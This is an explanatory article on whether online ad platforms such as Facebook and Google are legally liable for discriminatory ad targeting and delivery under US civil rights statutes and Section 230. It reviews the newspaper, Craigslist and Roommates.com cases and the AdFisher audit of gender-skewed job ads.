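# Legal liability of ad platforms for discriminatory advertising, and audits as evidence

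## How online ads reach people and which laws forbid discriminatory advertising

In law, discriminatory advertising is advertising that favours or excludes people because of a protected characteristic, which is a trait such as race, sex or age on which a given law forbids discrimination. Federal statutes of the 1960s already barred American employers and landlords from running ads that asked for men only or for white tenants. An online ad can divide people along the same lines without saying so, because a platform such as Facebook or Google shows each ad to only a fraction of its users. Whether the platform is liable, alongside the advertiser or instead of it, depends on who chose the audience, which statute covers the ad, and what people outside the company can prove. Much of the proof so far has come from audits, in which outsiders test a platform's behaviour, usually without access to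 its code or internal data.

### From the advertiser's order to the user's screen

Who sees an online ad depends on two separate choices. *Ad targeting* is the advertiser's choice of who may see it, made with tools the platform supplies. *Ad delivery* is the platform's choice, made by prediction and auction, of which users in the targeted group do see it. Facebook made the same distinction in a public overview of its ad system, which Social Media Today summarised.

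Suppose a trucking company buys a Facebook ad to recruit drivers. It uploads a picture and some text, labels the ad as a job ad, sets a budget and targets adults within fifty miles of its depot. It cannot target only men, because Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, does not let job advertisers target by sex. About half of the people who meet the company's criteria are women.

*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), written by engineers at Meta, describes how the company's system chooses which ad to show. When a user scrolls towards an empty ad slot, the system gathers the ads that could go to that user, narrows them down in several ranking stages and enters the remaining ads in an auction. The winning ad appears on the screen, which counts as one impression. The process repeats for each slot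 and each user.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks the ads in Meta's auction:

**total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score**

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a particular user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. The quality score is an estimate of how good the ad's text and image are. Timmaraju and colleagues write the formula as the sum of an advertiser bid and a "quality bid". The two versions are consistent because the advertiser bid in their version is the money value of one impression, which can be calculated by multiplying a price per click by the chance of a click.

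The trucking company usually sets only a budget, and Meta's software chooses the bid for each user. The advertiser doesn't see those bids, the action rates or the quality scores, as Imana and colleagues point out. Google's display auction uses similar inputs. It ranks ads by bids, campaign goals and quality score, according to Google's *About the Display Network ad auction*.

### How equal bids reach mostly men

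Some invented numbers show what the formula can do to a neutral order. The trucking company's bid is $2 per click for everybody. From past behaviour, the platform predicts that 3% of men who see the ad will click on it, and 2% of women. Let the quality score be worth one cent for both. The ad's total value is then:

- for a man, $2 × 0.03 + $0.01 = $0.07
- for a woman, $2 × 0.02 + $0.01 = $0.05

Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women in the area each have one free slot. The strongest rival ad has a total value of 4 cents in 30% of the slots, 6 cents in 50% and 8 cents in 20%, for men and women alike. The job ad's total value is 7 cents for men and 5 cents for women, so it wins 80% of the men's slots and 30% of the women's. It reaches 8,000 men and 3,000 women, an audience that is 73% male.

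*Skew* is the difference between the make-up of the people who saw an ad and that of a stated comparison group. Here the comparison group is the half-female target audience, and the skew is 23 percentage points. A gap of only one point in predicted clicks led to this larger skew because each slot has one winner, so an ad that is worth slightly less to show to women can lose most of their slots.

Other advertisers' bids can also skew a job ad's audience toward one sex. Suppose the employer bids the same for men and women and the platform predicts a 3% action rate for both, so the ad is worth 7 cents in every slot, but other advertisers pay more to reach women. If the highest rival bid exceeds 7 cents in 60% of the women's slots and 20% of the men's, the job ad reaches 4,000 women and 8,000 men, making two thirds of its audience male. *Discrimination in Online Advertising* (Datta, Datta and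 colleagues, 2018) describes this possibility for Google's auction and notes that Lambrecht and Tucker suspected it was behind a skew they had found in job ads on Facebook.

Someone who sees only the final audience cannot tell these cases apart. Datta and colleagues list four parties whose inputs may produce a skew: the platform, the advertiser, rival advertisers, and other users whose past clicks trained the system. They add that the platform always plays a part, because its system determines the effect of every input. Deleting the "sex" field from the data would not be enough to prevent a skew. A model can use browsing habits that correlate with sex to select much the same audience, and its designers may not know that it does.

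### The statutes

Several US laws contain an *advertising prohibition*, a rule against publishing an ad that indicates a preference based on a protected characteristic. Others have no such rule but forbid discrimination in the advertised job, home or loan. The table lists the main laws of both kinds.

| Law | Who must obey | Ads or dealings | Characteristics | Advertising prohibition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
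| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, section 704(b) | Employers, unions, employment agencies, joint union-employer training committees | Jobs, union membership, job referrals, training programmes | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Yes, with an exception where religion, sex or national origin is a genuine qualification for the job |
| Fair Housing Act, section 3604(c) | Anyone who makes, prints or publishes the ad, or causes this | Sale or rental of a dwelling | Race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status, national origin | Yes |
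| Fair Housing Act, sections 3604(a), (b), (f) and 3605 | Under 3604, no named class; under 3605, businesses that lend on, broker or appraise homes | Refusing a dwelling or making it unavailable; unequal terms or services; home loans | The same seven | No |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act, section 623(e) | Employers, unions, employment agencies | Jobs, union membership, job referrals | Age, from 40 up | Yes, with an exception where age is a genuine qualification |
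| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Creditors | Any aspect of a credit transaction | Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, use of consumer credit rights | Not in the statute; a regulation restricts what creditors may state in ads |
| State civil rights and public accommodation laws | Varies; often employers and landlords, and businesses open to the public | Varies | Varies; often a longer list than the federal one | In some states |

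The second column matters most for a platform. In the U.S. Code, section 704(b) applies only to the four kinds of organization in the first row, and an employer violates it by running a discriminatory ad for employment "by such an employer". Meta is an employer, but the trucking company's ad does not offer a job at Meta. A plaintiff would therefore have to show that the platform acts as an employment agency. Datta and colleagues concluded that a general advertising platform like Google's is unlikely to be liable under this section, however much it contributed to making the ad illegal.

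Housing law differs because section 3604 of the U.S. Code, *Discrimination in the sale or rental of housing and other prohibited practices*, names no class of defendant for advertising, so a newspaper or a website can break the rule as well as a landlord. The section does not specify when an ad "indicates" a preference. Courts have usually asked what the ad would suggest to an ordinary reader, a test that fits the words of an ad better than the choice of who receives it. Plaintiffs can also use section 3604(a), which makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" a dwelling because of race or another listed trait. They could argue that people who never see an ad for a flat have lost the chance to rent it.

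Like Title VII, the *Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967*, as published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, limits its ban on discriminatory advertising to employers, unions and employment agencies (section 623(e)). The Department of Labor lists "age 25 to 35" and "recent college graduates" as examples of wording that violates the ban. Section 623(f) contains a further defence for differences based on reasonable factors other than age.

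Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, long barred creditors from making any statement, in an ad or elsewhere, that would discourage a reasonable person, on a prohibited basis, from applying for credit. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau narrowed that ban to statements of intent to discriminate (CFPB, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026). Under the new rule, a creditor that directs an encouraging ad at one group is not treated as discouraging people outside it. On that reading, a lender could show a friendly loan ad only to men without being considered to have discouraged women. The change took effect on July 21 (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). Two civil rights and community groups sued to challenge it in October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*,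 2026).

State laws can fill some of these gaps. A public accommodation law requires businesses that are open to the public to serve people without discrimination. Under such a law, a plaintiff can argue that a platform serves its own users unequally, without having to show that it is an employer, a landlord or a lender. These laws can also cover ads for things the federal statutes in the table do not mention, such as insurance or college places. States can also set their own rules on unintended discrimination. New Jersey has done so, and lenders have asked a federal court to strike down its rule, as Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

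### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

*Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Lawyers often call it intentional discrimination, though it requires no hostility. The trucking company would be engaging in disparate treatment if it used a platform that still let advertisers exclude women, and hid its ad from them because few women had applied before. Under Title VII, sex need only be one of the motivating factors.

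*Disparate impact* means unjustified harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face, whatever the intent. For example, a landlord advertises a flat to everyone in a city, but the platform's system selects likely clickers and shows the ad mostly to white users. Another way of delivering the ad would have served the landlord as well and also reached Black users. The skew alone does not prove the claim, because the defendant may justify the practice. Courts assess the justification with a burden-shifting test.

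This second kind of claim is not available under every law. As the CFPB recounts, the Supreme Court has accepted it under Title VII's rules on employment practices (*Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, 1971) and under the Fair Housing Act (*Inclusive Communities*, 2015), and a plurality of the justices accepted it for age in employment (*Smith v. City of Jackson*, 2005). The Court has never ruled on credit, where the bureau now takes the position that no such claim exists. Lehman (2026), in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, notes that the 2015 decision also requires a strong causal connection between the policy and the harm. That connection is hard to show for ad delivery because many parties can contribute to a skew. Title VII similarly requires a plaintiff to tie the harm to a particular practice, unless the parts of the decision-making process cannot be separated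 for analysis.

Ad delivery systems make it hard to tell disparate treatment from disparate impact. If a model takes a user's recorded sex as an input and shows women fewer job ads as a result, a plaintiff can call that disparate treatment. If the model produces the same result from browsing history, disparate impact is the more natural claim, but the two cases look the same from outside the platform.

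### Section 230 and the possible defendants

Even where a statute applies to a platform, the platform has a defence that a newspaper lacks. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects providers and users of an "interactive computer service", which includes websites and apps. Courts may not treat them as "the publisher or speaker of any information" that comes from "another information content provider". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone wholly or partly responsible for creating or developing the information.

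Ad platforms invoke Section 230 because laws against discriminatory advertising can make them liable for publishing an ad. If a landlord writes "no children" and the platform posts it, the landlord provided the information, and the platform can ask the court not to treat it as the publisher. Platforms extend the argument to targeting, saying that the advertiser picked the audience and they only supplied the tools. The defence fails if the platform helped to develop what makes the ad unlawful, and courts test this by asking whether it made a material contribution to the illegality. The defence is hardest to apply to ad delivery, where the advertiser may not have asked the platform to divide the audience. Datta and colleagues argue that a service can lose its protection when it steers ads towards or away from a protected group without explicit instructions from the advertiser. A plaintiff who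 gets past Section 230 still has to prove that the platform broke a statute.

Who could be liable therefore depends on the facts. If a landlord excludes families with children and the platform carries out the order, both could be liable under section 3604(c), the landlord for causing the publication and the platform for publishing, subject to Section 230. If the landlord targets everyone but the delivery system favours white users, the platform is the more obvious defendant, because the landlord made no discriminatory choice and cannot see the bids that produced the skew. If an employer places a job ad for truck drivers with neutral targeting and it reaches mostly men, section 704(b) applies to the employer but probably not to the platform, even though the platform chose that audience.

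## Newspapers, Roommates.com and Craigslist: the earlier cases

Before the internet, an American newspaper could be liable for a discriminatory ad that somebody else had written. *Advertising and Marketing*, a guidance page from the federal housing department (HUD), lists newspapers and directories among the publishers bound by the Fair Housing Act's ban on discriminatory advertising. Title VII's ban on discriminatory job ads does not cover publishers, and the leading case on a newspaper's job ads arose under a city ordinance.

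### Job columns for men and women

In 1969 the *Pittsburgh Press* carried 248,000 help-wanted ads. Until that October it ran them in columns headed "Male Help Wanted", "Female Help Wanted" and "Male-Female Help Wanted". After the National Organization for Women complained to the city's Commission on Human Relations, the paper changed the first two headings to "Jobs—Male Interest" and "Jobs—Female Interest". Advertisers chose the column, and the paper asked those who didn't whether they wanted a man or a woman.

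Many of the ads were neutrally worded. In *Pittsburgh Press Co. v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations*, Justice Powell (1973) reprinted two that one employment agency ran on the same Sunday. Each listed only job titles and salaries. The salary for accountants was $10,000 on the men's list and $6,000 on the women's, but only the column headings showed which list was for which sex.

Pittsburgh's ordinance, like Title VII, banned discriminatory job ads by employers, employment agencies and unions. It also barred "any person" from aiding a discriminatory employment practice, and the commission used that clause against the newspaper. Title VII's section on advertising has no such clause, so the case does not show that a newspaper or website would be liable under Title VII.

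The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the commission's order did not violate the freedom of the press. Powell reasoned that the ads only proposed a commercial transaction, and the First Amendment did not then protect purely commercial advertising. The newspaper argued that choosing where to put an ad was an editorial judgment, but Powell answered that the heading and the ad together made "an integrated commercial statement", with much the same message as an openly discriminatory ad. Hiring by sex was also illegal, and a city could stop a newspaper from advertising an illegal transaction whether the offending words appeared in the ad or in a heading such as "Narcotics for Sale". The Court later gave truthful commercial advertising some protection, but not advertising for illegal transactions.

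Chief Justice Burger, in dissent, thought that the First Amendment protected a newspaper's layout. He relied partly on a notice in which the paper told readers that it sorted the ads for their convenience, because most jobs "generally appeal more to persons of one sex than the other". An online platform could defend its ad delivery in similar terms, since it shows each ad to the people it expects to be interested. But a woman reading the *Pittsburgh Press* could also look through the men's column, while a woman using a platform has no similar way to find a job ad that it does not deliver to her.

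### The ordinary reader test

Housing ads can also indicate a preference without stating one. In *Ragin v. New York Times Co.* (2d Cir. 1991), four Black home-seekers and a fair housing group sued the newspaper for property ads it had published over a twenty-year period. They alleged that virtually none of the thousands of models in the ads were Black, and that the few Black people shown mostly appeared as doormen, maintenance workers, entertainers or athletes.

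The Times argued that, without other evidence of intent, an ad was illegal only if it was discriminatory on its face, and gave burning crosses and swastikas as examples. The federal appeals court that covers New York found this far too narrow. Under its *ordinary reader test*, a housing ad violates section 3604(c) if it suggests to an ordinary reader that the advertiser prefers or disfavours a particular race for the home. The court took the test from earlier appeals rulings, beginning with *United States v. Hunter* in 1972.

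A plaintiff does not have to prove intent under this test because the statute forbids ads that "indicate" a preference, and what an ad indicates depends on its message. The advertiser's purpose may help a court interpret that message. The Second Circuit gave the example of an advertiser who wants to reach a largely white group of customers and creates ads that discourage Black customers. Those ads are unlawful even if the advertiser had no racial motive. A plaintiff can also establish liability by proving intent, as a federal appeals court noted in *Housing Opportunities Made Equal Inc v. Cincinnati Enquirer Inc*, another 1991 newspaper case.

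In *Ragin*, the court refused the Times's request to dismiss the case before trial because the plaintiffs might be able to prove what they alleged. It did not find that the Times had broken the law. The trial judge had dismissed the plaintiffs' separate claim under section 3604(a), which forbids making homes unavailable because of race, and they did not appeal that ruling.

The ordinary reader test is less useful when an advertiser discriminates by choosing who sees the ad, but a housing regulation covers that case. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Discriminatory advertisements, statements and notices* (as current in January 2025) lists as an example of discriminatory advertising "selecting media or locations" that deny information about housing to part of the market because of a protected characteristic. A landlord who wants white tenants and advertises only in a newspaper with few Black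 readers could violate this rule even if the ad itself was innocuous. The words "because of race" suggest that the reason for the selection matters, which makes the rule harder to apply when nobody consciously chose the audience.

### Craigslist and the messenger's defence

In 1996, Congress passed Section 230, which gives online services a defence that newspapers lack. It was a response to a New York ruling that held the online service Prodigy responsible for a libel on one of its message boards. The court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it deleted some offensive messages, so a service that deleted nothing would have been safer. Section 230 is a general rule with exceptions for areas such as federal criminal law and intellectual property, but not for the Fair Housing Act.

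In early 2008 two federal appeals courts applied the rule to housing ads. In one case, a Chicago civil rights group sued Craigslist under section 3604(c) because some landlords had posted notices on the site saying "NO MINORITIES" or "No children". Chief Judge Easterbrook (2008) ruled for Craigslist in *Chicago Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, Inc. v. Craigslist, Inc*, based on a close reading of the two statutes. Craigslist had not written the notices, so it could be liable only as their publisher, and Section 230 forbids courts to treat it as one.

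Section 3604(c) also covers anyone who "causes" a discriminatory ad, and the group argued that Craigslist had done so. Easterbrook replied that on such a broad view of causation, people who save money cause bank robberies, because without savers there would be no banks. To cause a discriminatory ad, a service must bring about the particular statement or its discriminatory content. Nothing in Craigslist's service induced anyone to express a preference for discrimination, such as a lower price for people who did so.

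Easterbrook also doubted that the site could screen its ads well. Users posted more than 30 million notices a month, and fewer than 30 people ran the system. A filter that blocked the word "white" would also block an ad for a "red brick house with white trim". He said the group could instead use the notices to find and sue landlords who discriminate.

Easterbrook read Section 230 as blocking claims that depend on treating the website as a publisher or speaker, and he declined to call it a general immunity. His reading leaves room for a claim based on something else the website did, though he did not have to decide what such a claim would look like.

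### Roommates.com and the test of material contribution

Roommates.com, which matched people who had a spare room with people who needed one, was more involved in its users' choices. Before they could search or post, users had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children. They also had to select their preferences on the same points from menus. The site displayed the answers on profile pages and used them to hide listings and select email alerts. A parent, for example, received no alert about a room whose owner had specified "no children". The site also invited additional comments in a blank text box, where some users asked for white roommates or ruled out Black Muslims.

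Two fair housing councils sued, and an eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided the Section 230 question in April 2008. Writing for eight of the judges, Chief Judge Kozinski (2008), in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC*, considered each feature of the site separately:

| Feature | Who supplied the part alleged to be unlawful | Section 230 protection |
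|---|---|---|
| Questions about sex, orientation and children | The site wrote them and made users answer | No |
| Profile pages showing the answers | Users, choosing from the site's menus because they had to | No |
| Search and email filters | The site, which chose the criteria and applied users' answers | No |
| Additional comments | Users, in their own words and without specific guidance | Yes |

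A website loses protection for information it helped to "develop", a word the statute does not define. If every improvement to a user's content counted as development, almost any website would lose its protection. If only content written by the site counted, the word would add nothing to "create", which appears beside it in the statute. Kozinski chose a meaning between the two, now known as the *material contribution test*, under which a website develops unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". The compulsory questions met the test because they required users to state the preferences that the councils said were illegal. The comment box did not, because the site published whatever users wrote and asked for nothing discriminatory.

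A *neutral tool* is a feature that users can turn to lawful or unlawful ends without the website contributing to the illegality. Kozinski gave several examples:

- A search engine keeps its protection when somebody uses it to look for a "white roommate".
- A dating site can make users state their race and religion and let others search by them, because it is legal to choose a date on those grounds.
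- A housing site can let users set their own criteria for the emails they receive, even if some of them screen out a race, so long as it does not require discriminatory criteria.
- An editor can correct the spelling of a message, but not delete the "not" from "did not steal the artwork" and so turn it into a libel.

The same menu can be neutral on a dating site and a material contribution to illegality on a housing site, because the law forbids different things in each setting. Kozinski added that courts should resolve close cases in the website's favour, since Section 230 is meant to spare websites the cost of litigation as well as liability.

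The two 2008 rulings are easy to reconcile on their facts. Craigslist's listings resembled the comment box at Roommates.com, and both courts shielded the website from liability for free text it had done nothing to make discriminatory. Sorting and filtering raised a harder question, on which Judge McKeown and two colleagues dissented in Roommates.com. She pointed out that the statute includes tools to "filter", "pick", "choose" and "organize" content among the functions of a protected service. She argued that if filtering by sex was a material contribution, so was Google's display of suitable listings to someone who searched for a Christian female roommate. She also objected that the majority had made protection depend on whether the content was unlawful, when no court had yet decided that it was. Kozinski replied that a court need only consider what the plaintiff alleges to be unlawful, and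 can leave the proof for later.

McKeown's caution about the housing law proved justified. Goldman (2008), in *Roommates.com Denied 230 Immunity by Ninth Circuit En Banc (With My Comments)*, noted that the ruling sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the site had violated the Fair Housing Act. The trial court found that it had, ordered it to stop and awarded the councils $494,714.40 in legal fees. In February 2012 a three-judge panel overturned these decisions. Kozinski (2012), in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommate.com, LLC*, held that the Act does not cover the choice of a roommate. The Act applies to a "dwelling", which he read as an independent living unit, partly to avoid conflict with the constitutional freedom to choose one's close relationships. Because users could lawfully discriminate in choosing roommates, the site could lawfully help them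 do so.

In 2012, after more than eight years of litigation, the court ruled that Roommates.com, which had lost Section 230 protection, had broken no housing law. The ruling left the material contribution test in place. It also offers little protection to a platform that advertises whole flats, since Kozinski's opinion called it "quite clear" that the site's conduct would have been a violation if the Act had applied to shared homes. The Los Angeles Times' *Roommate-finder doesn’t facilitate discrimination, court rules* reported that the councils' lawyer, Elizabeth Brancart, worried about housing that falls between shared homes and whole flats, such as boarding houses with a shared bathroom.

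### Is the audience part of the ad?

Suppose a landlord writes an unobjectionable ad for a flat, and a platform shows it only to white users. If "information" in Section 230 means the words and pictures, the landlord supplied all of it. The platform only decided where to send it, and publishers ordinarily decide where material appears. McKeown's list of protected functions supports that view.

The older cases offer some support for the opposite view. In *Pittsburgh Press*, the placement of a neutral ad became part of its message, although that ruling concerned free speech and a heading that every reader could see. The housing regulation treats selecting an audience as a form of discriminatory advertising in itself. In Roommates.com, the councils alleged that hiding listings from certain people was unlawful, and the site lost its protection for doing so. Datta and colleagues build on these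 cases when they argue that a platform can lose its protection because of how an ad is targeted, whatever its text.

Even if the audience is part of an ad's content, a court has to decide who contributed the unlawful part. An optional menu that lets a landlord exclude families looks rather like the email criteria that Kozinski called protected, though a menu designed for housing ads might look more like the one at Roommates.com. Later suits over Facebook's targeting tools depended on that comparison. It is harder for a platform to attribute the results of ad delivery to its customer, but it can argue that it ranks users by predicted interest, much as a search engine ranks pages, and never asked anyone for an unlawful preference. The 2008 rulings do not settle whether such a system is a neutral tool when its predictions divide users by race or sex.

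## Google's job ads and the legal analysis by Datta and colleagues

Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) found, in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, that Google's ad network showed ads for executive jobs far more often to simulated men than to simulated women. In *Discrimination in Online Advertising* (2018), the three computer scientists worked with Jael Makagon and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, to consider whether anyone had broken the law.

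### The AdFisher experiment

Google's Ad Settings page let users see and edit part of the profile that Google kept on them, including their gender. The researchers wrote a program called AdFisher that opened copies of the Firefox browser with no history or cookies, so that each one looked like a new user. In May 2014 they ran 1,000 of these browsers in 100 batches of ten. The program set the gender to male for a random half of each batch and to female for the rest. Every browser then loaded the same 100 employment websites, to suggest a job search, and recorded the text ads that Google placed on the *Times of India* website. The run took 45 hours and collected 43,393 ads.

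The researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, on the ads that 900 of the browsers had received, so they didn't need to guess in advance which ads would differ. The classifier then labeled the other 100 browsers as male or female from their ads alone. It was right 93% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

A *permutation test* measures how easily chance could produce such a score. If the gender setting had no effect on the ads, the labels "male" and "female" would be arbitrary, and the classifier's answers should fit reshuffled labels about as well as the real ones. The test therefore keeps the ads and the answers fixed and reshuffles the labels many times. The p-value is the share of reshuffles in which the answers fit the labels at least as well as they fit the real ones.

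In a single batch of ten browsers, five of them male, there are 252 ways to choose which five carry the male label. If the classifier got all ten right, only one of the 252 arrangements would fit that well, and the p-value would be 1/252, or about 0.4%. The 100 test browsers came in ten such batches, which allow far too many arrangements to check, so AdFisher sampled a million. It reshuffled labels only within a batch, because the ads on offer change over time. Corrected for the five gender experiments the team ran, the p-value was below 0.00005.

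Two ads from the Barrett Group, a career coaching firm, were the strongest signs of a male browser. One was titled "$200k+ Jobs - Execs Only". Google showed the pair 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. The strongest signs of a female browser were ads for a general job board and a car dealer.

Because the program assigned gender at random and treated the browsers identically otherwise, the researchers could conclude that the gender setting caused the difference, but not who was responsible for it. They controlled what Google knew about the user and recorded which ads came back, but they could not see how those ads were selected. The results could have looked the same whether the Barrett Group had asked for men only or Google's software had learned that men click on such ads more often. Later researchers bought their own ads so that they could also control the advertiser's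 choices.

The result also weakened when the researchers repeated the experiment in July 2014 on the same site, on the *Guardian*, and with some extra browsing beforehand. The classifier's accuracy fell to between 55% and 57%, which was not statistically significant. In the direct repeat, the Barrett Group's ads appeared 48 times, down from 2,170. All 48 went to male browsers, but that was too few to establish a pattern. The May result is therefore strong evidence about one firm's ads over about two days. It doesn't show how often Google's ads generally differed by gender, or how many real women missed an ad. The researchers called the result discrimination but did not claim that anyone had broken a law.

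### The possible causes

Datta and colleagues classify the possible explanations in two ways. One list covers who supplied the input that led to the difference:

| Who | What they may have done |
|---|---|
| Google alone | Programmed the system to show the ad less often to women, for example because staff thought the product appealed to men |
| The Barrett Group | Targeted men openly, used other categories or keywords as a cover for targeting men, or chose such categories without realising their effect |
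| Other advertisers | Bid more for women or aimed competing ads at them |
| Other users | Clicked in ways that taught Google's system that men like this ad more than women do, that women prefer other ads, or that some competing ads appeal mainly to women |
| Several parties | Some combination of these |

The other list covers how the selection came to correlate with gender. The system or the advertiser may have used gender itself, or a proxy chosen because it correlates with gender. An advertiser may also have chosen a trait for another reason while knowing that it correlates with gender, as a firm seeking senior executives might. The trait may also correlate with gender without anyone knowing.

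The Barrett Group denied targeting by gender and told a newspaper that it wanted people over 45 with high pay and executive experience. Among real users, those criteria would probably favour men. The simulated users, however, had no age, salary or career, and they had all visited the same sites. If Google's system treated the male browsers as more likely to be executives, it must have applied a pattern learned from real people to browsers that differed only in their gender setting. Google suggested instead that other advertisers had outbid the firm for women.

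Datta and colleagues bought ads themselves to find out what an advertiser could have done. Google let them target employment ads explicitly by gender, and its review process did not reject those ads. They also ran a housing ad aimed at interests that correlate with gender. In about 24 hours, that ad received over 23,000 impressions, 75% of them from men. The Barrett Group could therefore have aimed its ads at men, directly or through proxies, though the tests cannot show that it did. Google's policy at the time barred advertisers from using race, religion or sexual orientation for interest-based ads, but it did not list gender as sensitive information.

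### From a hidden audience to an unlawful ad

Datta and colleagues base their legal argument on housing law, because the Fair Housing Act's ban on discriminatory ads applies to anyone who publishes one. They first argue that choosing an audience can indicate a preference even when the ad's wording is neutral. They cite the housing regulation on selecting media, the ban on separate job columns for men and women, and *United States v. City of Warren* (1998), in which a federal appeals court counted a city's refusal to publicise jobs outside a largely white county as evidence of discrimination.

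A good motive is no defence on this view. In *Capaci v. Katz & Besthoff* (1983), another appeals court found a company's job ad unlawful. The woman who placed the company's ads had only tried to get the best results, based on her experience of which sex would be more interested in a vacancy. An ad delivery system makes a similar prediction about who will be interested in an ad.

The next premise is that choosing the audience is part of publishing the ad. The paper relies on *Mayers v. Ridley*, a 1972 case about a public office that kept property records containing racial restrictions. The court read "publication" to include "all devices for making public racial preferences" in property sales. Under this premise, the housing law covers the platform, but the platform can also invoke Section 230.

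The argument therefore also needs the premise that a platform contributes materially to the illegality when it chooses the audience itself. The material contribution test comes from Roommates.com, and a later appeals court explained in *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014) that it depends on who is responsible for what makes the content unlawful. If an ad's words are harmless and only its audience is discriminatory, the party that picked the audience supplied the unlawful part. Datta and colleagues conclude that the platform becomes a co-developer of the ad and that Section 230 may not protect it.

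The first premise is the weakest because it is hard to reconcile with the ordinary reader test. A man who receives a Barrett Group ad sees neutral text, and a woman who doesn't receive it sees nothing, so neither has an obvious reason to infer a preference.

Datta and colleagues reply that a user might click on the "about this ad" symbol, or notice that gender is the only fact listed in Ad Settings and suspect that it determines the ads. They admit that this "may argue too much", since a user with so little information could suspect the same of an ad shown to everybody. They add that an analysis like AdFisher's reveals the preference more effectively than the subtle racial signals that courts have already banned. They may be right, but the analysis requires a thousand browsers and a permutation test, which an ordinary reader would not run.

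A better reply is that the ordinary reader test is only one way to prove a violation. As the paper says, it would be odd to forbid a men's column that women could read but allow one that they cannot see. *Real Women in Trucking v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi, 2022), a discrimination complaint discussed below, cites rulings that support this approach. In *United States v. Real Estate One* (1977), a court found that a company had engaged in unlawful racial steering by advertising homes in publications read mainly by one racial group, without placing ads elsewhere to balance them. In *Martinez v. Optimus Properties* (2017), a court found viable a claim that landlords had kept information from Latinos, disabled people and families with children by advertising selectively.

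But in those cases people chose the outlets, so the rulings are a poor guide to software that finds a mostly male audience through browsing habits nobody has examined.

The housing regulation on selecting media also carries less weight than it did in 2018. As Chang (2026) explains in *Algorithm as Agent*, the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges may not defer to an agency's reading of a statute just because the statute is ambiguous. A court would now have to decide for itself whether an ad can "indicate" a preference through a choice of audience that its readers cannot see. A plaintiff could instead sue under section 3604(a), which does not use the word "indicate", but would then have to show that people who missed the ad lost access to the home.

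### The four scenarios

Datta and colleagues apply their argument to four versions of the facts, each with a single cause. For each version, they ask whether Section 230 would protect Google from liability under a law, such as the Fair Housing Act, that applies to any publisher.

In the first, the advertiser selects men from Google's menu. Datta and colleagues think Section 230 probably protects Google here, because it offered the gender option without requiring anyone to use it. On their reasoning, the option is a neutral tool, and the choice of audience is information from the advertiser. This troubles them because the same reasoning could protect Facebook's former option to exclude users by "Ethnic Affinities", such as African American. Their conclusion is open to doubt for housing ads, because Google wrote the menu and a landlord has few lawful reasons to hide an ad for a flat from women.

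Suppose instead that the advertiser asks Google to show the ad to everyone, but Google's learning system shows it mostly to men because it predicts more clicks from them. The advertiser didn't make that choice and may not know about it. Datta and colleagues conclude that Google alone is responsible for the targeting, so it loses Section 230 protection and could be liable under the Fair Housing Act. This is the strongest case for their theory, but they describe it as one in which "Google alone selects gender". A learning system may instead select likely clickers by traits that correlate with gender, which is among the possible causes the paper lists. A plaintiff would then have to persuade the court that the law forbids the resulting audience regardless of how the software selected it.

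Keywords are harder to classify. In *Goddard v. Google* (2009), a court held that Google's keyword suggestion tool was neutral because advertisers could accept or reject the suggestions. In *800-JR Cigar v. GoTo.com* (2006), another court refused Section 230 protection to a search service that let advertisers bid on a trademark, because the alleged fraud lay in the bidding process. Datta and colleagues conclude that Google is protected if it only offers keywords for ads beside search results, but may lose protection if it uses them to decide which people receive an ad. The result would also depend on the words. If a landlord chose "fishing" and the system treated this as a request for people who resemble anglers, the landlord and the system would both have contributed to a mostly male audience.

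In the last scenario, the advertiser bids equally for men and women, but others outbid it for women. Datta and colleagues hold Google just as responsible as if there had been no bidding, because advertisers decide only what to pay and Google decides who sees each ad. They think existing case law would deny Google Section 230 protection. But Google also makes the final placement when an advertiser selects men, and in that case they attribute the choice to the advertiser. The difference may be that no one in the auction asked for a male audience for this ad. Even so, a cosmetics company may lawfully pay more to reach women, and an auction that sells each slot to the highest bidder looks more neutral than a model that predicts behaviour by sex. Easterbrook's objection to broad ideas of causation in the Craigslist case would be hard to answer here. A disparate impact claim might do better, because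 a plaintiff could argue that Google should have designed the auction to limit its effect on housing ads.

The paper also says that a mixture of advertiser and platform choices probably produced the AdFisher result. The mixture matters because, in the paper's scenarios, the same 1,852 and 318 impressions could leave Google protected from liability or exposed to it, depending on facts that only Google and its advertisers could supply.

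### The employment agency question

On the actual facts, Datta and colleagues found no apparent violation. The ads concerned careers, so the relevant law was Title VII, and neither company seemed to be covered by its ban on discriminatory advertising. The Barrett Group, which coached executives, did not seem to be tied to particular employers or to promise its clients jobs with them, so it was probably not an employment agency.

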